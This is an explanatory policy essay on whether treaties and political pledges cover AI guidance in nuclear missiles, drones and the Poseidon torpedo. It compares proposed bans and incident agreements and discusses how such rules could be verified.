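Governments have agreed on who may acquire weapons of mass destruction and, more loosely, on who should decide to use them. No international agreement covers what a weapon's software does between launch and arrival. A nuclear power could build a missile that chooses its own route, and perhaps its own target, without breaking any promise it has made about human control, as long as a person gave the order to fire.

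### Keeping drones from armed groups and other states

The most binding rule, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, prohibits all states from helping armed groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. States must also pass laws and maintain export controls to keep such groups from obtaining them. The resolution defines means of delivery as missiles, rockets and other uncrewed systems "specially designed for such use", which excludes a drone built to carry parcels, even if somebody could adapt it. The resolution also doesn't restrict what nuclear powers build for themselves.

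The Missile Technology Control Regime covers sales between states. Seven industrial democracies set it up in 1987, and it now has 35 members, including Russia but not China. Members normally refuse to export any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and judge most smaller ones case by case. A simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kilograms. Because chemical and biological weapons can be lighter, members also normally refuse to export a missile of any size if they think the buyer intends it for weapons of mass destruction.

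A large drone that steers itself is subject to the same threshold as one with a remote pilot. Range is measured one way, so a drone that can fly 1,500 kilometres out and 1,500 back counts as having a range of about 3,000 kilometres. Measuring one way makes sense for a rule about delivery, since an owner willing to lose the drone could use it as a cruise missile.

The United States has loosened its interpretation of the Missile Technology Control Regime's rules for drones. In 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as part of the regime's less restricted category. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and said it would review exports of advanced drones much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. The regime is not legally binding, and other members do not have to follow the American interpretation.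 But the changes will probably lead more countries to own long-range drones with large payloads, and a later government in any of them could try to use the drones to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

### Promises of human control

In a July 2022 working paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House.

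Neither statement is legally binding or assigns anyone to check compliance. No government appears to have withdrawn from either. Horowitz (2026) still lists all four countries as having said they would keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, likewise treats the Biden–Xi statement as an agreement about who decides to use nuclear weapons. That statement rests on a conversation between the two leaders, and Biden left office two months later.

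If a president orders a nuclear strike on an air base and the missile finds its own route there, the Biden–Xi statement permits it because a person decided to use the weapon. The 2022 promise is broader because it also covers "executing" the decision, which somebody could argue includes steering. But nobody controls a Trident missile after launch either, and the three governments that made the promise surely did not mean to outlaw their own missiles.

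If the president orders a strike on any air base in a region and the missile picks one, the Biden–Xi statement still seems to permit it. The 2022 promise is harder to reconcile with such a missile, because choosing what to destroy is plainly a critical action. A government that wanted the missile could reply that the president had approved every base in the region as a target, and nobody has the authority to settle that argument.

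Su and colleagues found that states broadly agree on human control over nuclear decisions but have not specified which actions people must control. Some governments may take "human control" to mean that a person approves each important step, while others may take it to mean only that a person supervises and can intervene. The second meaning would allow much more AI guidance, at least while the supervisor had a radio link to the missile or drone.

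The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before deployment.

A missile that chose its own route to a target picked by its operators would count as semi-autonomous under this directive and would not normally need the review. One that chose its own target would need the review, but it could pass. The directive therefore sets a procedure rather than a ban, and an administration can rewrite it without congressional approval.

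In February 2023 the United States published a declaration on the responsible military use of AI that repeated its promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but it left that passage out of the version it opened to other countries in November. Horowitz reports that sixty countries have endorsed the declaration.

### The United Nations and the NPT

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, its first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution demanded that humans control and oversee the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send nuclear orders, until all nuclear weapons are gone. According to the UN voting record, 118 states voted in favour, 9 voted against and 44 abstained.

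The nine states that voted against the resolution included Russia, Israel, North Korea, the United States, Britain and France, although the last three had made a very similar promise three years earlier. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

These votes are weak evidence that any of the governments wants a computer to launch its missiles. The American delegation had attacked another resolution on military AI as a step towards "a global governance regime", and Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* explains the American vote on the nuclear resolution in the same way. A government may reject a limit from the UN even if it would accept that limit as its own policy. It may also want room to keep adopting AI for other nuclear tasks.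 The commander of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission, where it helps analyse and interpret data (Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026)).

The NPT review conference in spring 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, the third in a row to fail over a single regional dispute (Goodman, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026). It also failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

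At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to a different treaty, which bans nuclear weapons, called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The parties' warning about AI, like Resolution 80/23, concerned command and early-warning systems, so even full compliance would leave missile and drone guidance unregulated.

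Talks on autonomous weapons in general could eventually lead to broader rules. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows how many governments back such talks in principle. A treaty on weapons that select their own targets would cover nuclear missiles that do so unless it exempted nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers would probably insist on that exemption before joining.

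### What New START counted

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, took effect in 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Officials counted every warhead on each missile, but counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

New START covered weapons by type, regardless of how they were guided. Russia had to count its Avangard glide vehicles because ballistic missiles launch them. An uncrewed heavy bomber would arguably have counted too, since the treaty defined heavy bombers by range and armament and did not mention a crew.

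New START's limits did not cover Poseidon or Burevestnik. Poseidon is a torpedo, not a ballistic missile or a bomber, and the treaty did not limit ground-launched cruise missiles such as Burevestnik, whatever their range. A side that thought the other was developing a new kind of strategic weapon could raise the matter in a joint commission but could not force the other to accept a limit. Russia maintained that the treaty did not apply to either weapon. Neither was known to be in service when New START expired, so the two governments never had to settle the question.

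The end of New START therefore removed no restriction on AI guidance, but it left the United States and Russia free to deploy as many warheads as they like. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, warned in July 2026 that both arsenals could grow for the first time in decades. Horowitz raises the possibility that larger arsenals could reduce the need for more dangerous uses of AI. If that is right, a new treaty with much lower limits should also cover guidance, or it might encourage countries to build the weapons it leaves out.

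The treaty's provisions for verification and consultation also ended when it expired. Each side had been entitled to 18 inspections a year, though the last took place before the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The two sides had also exchanged data and notices about their forces, and some of the measurements that missiles transmit during test flights. The treaty's joint commission was the obvious place to discuss Poseidon, and nothing has replaced it.

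The Seabed Treaty of 1971, which both Russia and the United States have joined, might restrict one version of Poseidon. It forbids states to place nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 miles from their coasts, so a torpedo left for months on the bottom of the Atlantic would seem to violate it. Russia could argue that a vehicle able to move away is only resting there, as a submarine might. Nobody has tested that argument, and a Poseidon that kept moving would not fall under the ban.

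### Three proposals

Hruby and Miller proposed a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons in their 2021 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Their criteria for full autonomy include the ability to avoid interceptors and to identify a target without human involvement. Under their proposal, an agreement could permit some semi-autonomous features as engineers came to understand them better. No state would have to scrap anything it has today, which makes the ban much easier to accept than most disarmament measures.

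One argument for the proposed ban is that the technology is immature, but that argument gets weaker as AI improves. The other is that an adversary can't predict what a manoeuvring, loitering weapon will do and may assume the worst. This argument should last longer, because better software would not remove that danger and might increase it.

Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, two experts on nuclear policy, have suggested a narrower rule. As Hruby and Miller describe it, the rule would ban or limit fully autonomous nuclear weapons that nobody can recall or redirect in a crisis. A weapon could navigate the ocean alone for a year if operators could still recall it. Hruby and Miller thought the idea might deserve consideration once the technology had matured, but preferred a complete ban for now because it seemed more prudent and probably easier to verify.

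Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems that would not ban anything. His model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share information and notify each other about naval movements to avoid misreading them. He credits the 1972 agreement with reducing the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". The new agreement would encourage states to share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and to tell one another when something goes wrong. He thinks it could build on the existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea.

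Nobody outside Russia knows which kind of weapon Poseidon is, so the table applies each proposal to four possible versions. The results show how differently the proposals would work.

| Version of Poseidon | Hruby and Miller's ban | Cox and Williams's limit | Horowitz's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a preset track to a preset city, with no radio link | Permitted | Permitted, because it is not fully autonomous | Permitted |
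| Roams and evades pursuers by itself, but obeys recall orders | Probably forbidden | Permitted | Permitted, with notice of accidents |
| Roams and evades pursuers by itself, with no recall | Probably forbidden | Forbidden or limited | Permitted, with notice of accidents |
| Finds and attacks ships by itself, with no recall | Forbidden | Forbidden or limited | Permitted, with notice of accidents |

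It is unclear whether a weapon needs every ability on Hruby and Miller's list, or only some of them, to count as autonomous. They judged that Poseidon was probably semi-autonomous, so by their reading the ban might not cover the weapon most people would expect it to stop.

Neither ban covers the version in the first row, although it would be as hard to stop during a ceasefire as the other versions without a link. Cox and Williams's limit excludes it because of the words "fully autonomous". Removing those words would extend the limit to this version, but also to every ballistic missile, and no nuclear power would sign such a limit.

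A treaty could ban any nuclear delivery vehicle that can travel for more than ten hours after launch without obeying a recall order. Ballistic missiles arrive within about half an hour, and a cruise missile with a range of 5,000 kilometres, flying at 800 kilometres an hour, takes a little over six hours. Without mentioning AI, the ban would cover Poseidon, which travels only 700 nautical miles in ten hours at its reported top speed, and Burevestnik, which flew for 15 hours in October 2025. The ten-hour limit is arbitrary, but some limit between seven and fifteen hours would probably exempt the missiles now in service.

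Such a rule has weaknesses. Russia might promise that Poseidon obeyed recall orders, and nobody could easily check. Russia might also refuse to discuss a ban on two of its own weapons without something in return, most likely limits on American missile defence.

Horowitz's agreement would be far easier to negotiate, and it addresses a danger that the bans do not. If an armed drone strayed towards a border, its owner would need a quick and familiar way to report the fault. But a state planning an attack could send the same message. Horowitz acknowledges that it is hard to prove a software failure was accidental, and he expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. It might still help in a crisis if the two sides had already exchanged many truthful reports about minor failures.

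Péczeli (2024) argues that arms control for new technologies should manage competition rather than limit their development. This approach describes Horowitz's proposal well and is realistic for software, which states will keep developing for conventional weapons. It is less persuasive for nuclear delivery. No government is known to have a fully autonomous nuclear weapon, so a ban now would require states to give up very little, whereas a ban adopted after several states had deployed such weapons would have to remove them.

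### Checking what nobody can see

Under New START, inspectors could stand beside an opened missile and count the warheads under their covers. Inspectors checking a rule about software would have nothing comparable to count. Horowitz points out that a system's level of autonomy is "not directly observable". A weapon's owner would also be unlikely to let a rival read its software.

Even a complete inspection would be reliable only until the next software update. Taking warheads out of storage and fitting them to missiles takes time and people, and satellites may detect it. But technicians could load new guidance software inside a closed hangar, perhaps in an afternoon.

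Cryptography could help inspectors a little. A state could give them a hash of its guidance software, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file that changes if anybody alters the file. The state would not have to reveal the software itself, and inspectors could later check that the hash was the same. This would tell them that the file had not changed, but not what the software did or whether the weapon was running it. The state would also sometimes have good reasons to change the software, such as to fix a safety fault.

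Flight tests provide some evidence about a weapon's software, because a rival can track the weapon and might receive the measurements it transmits if the states agreed to share them. A course change in response to an unplanned obstacle would reveal something about the software, but observers can't easily distinguish such a reaction from a preprogrammed turn. A state could also test its more advanced software on a conventional drone instead.

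AI could improve other kinds of monitoring. Hruby and Miller expect it to help analysts search satellite images and trade records for signs of secret weapons programmes. In 2019 and 2020 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the research group C4ADS used AI to examine public trade data and found that it could expose otherwise unknown companies that might be involved in nuclear trade. These methods are good at finding factories, shipments and launch sites, but a change to a weapon's software need not leave any trace in satellite images or trade records.

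It may therefore be better to regulate something inspectors can see. CNAS (2022) points out that arms control can cover whole weapons or particular features, and can apply at many stages, from research and production to how armed forces use a weapon. For AI guidance, the most useful visible features would be cockpits, equipment for carrying nuclear weapons, and how forces patrol.

A ban on nuclear weapons aboard aircraft without a cockpit would be fairly easy to check while the aircraft was on the ground. Inspectors could look for seats, controls and life support, and examine whether a drone had the fittings and wiring to carry and arm a nuclear bomb. American and Russian inspectors have experience with such checks, because the United States showed Russia that it had converted B-1B bombers to conventional use.

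A simple cockpit rule would not work for the B-21, because inspectors could not tell from its seats whether a crew was aboard on a particular mission. A rule for such aircraft would have to cover their use, for instance by forbidding any flight with nuclear weapons and no crew. Inspectors could watch crews board for a declared exercise, but they could not check a secret flight at night.

Rival states could promise to keep nuclear warheads away from the bases of uncrewed aircraft in peacetime, which would prevent the routine nuclear-armed patrols that worry critics most. This promise would be easier to verify than limits on software, because warheads need guarded storage and special vehicles that satellites can look for, and inspectors could visit the bases at short notice. A state could still move warheads in during a crisis, but its rival would have a chance of noticing before the first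 drone took off. Governments that want uncrewed patrols to protect their second-strike capability would have to give up that protection, so the states with the strongest reasons to build the drones would be the hardest to persuade.

The simplest rule for Poseidon would limit the number of torpedoes. Each is 24 metres long, so it needs a special submarine and special facilities on shore. Outsiders already estimate how many Poseidons each submarine can carry, and inspectors could count launch tubes much as they used to count missiles. A treaty could ban the torpedoes or let Russia exchange some of its missiles for them under a common ceiling. Either rule would apply to every version in the table, whatever Russia said about the software. Counting tubes would not show whether a submarine had left a Poseidon on the seabed, but inspectors could compare the number of torpedoes aboard before and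 after a patrol.
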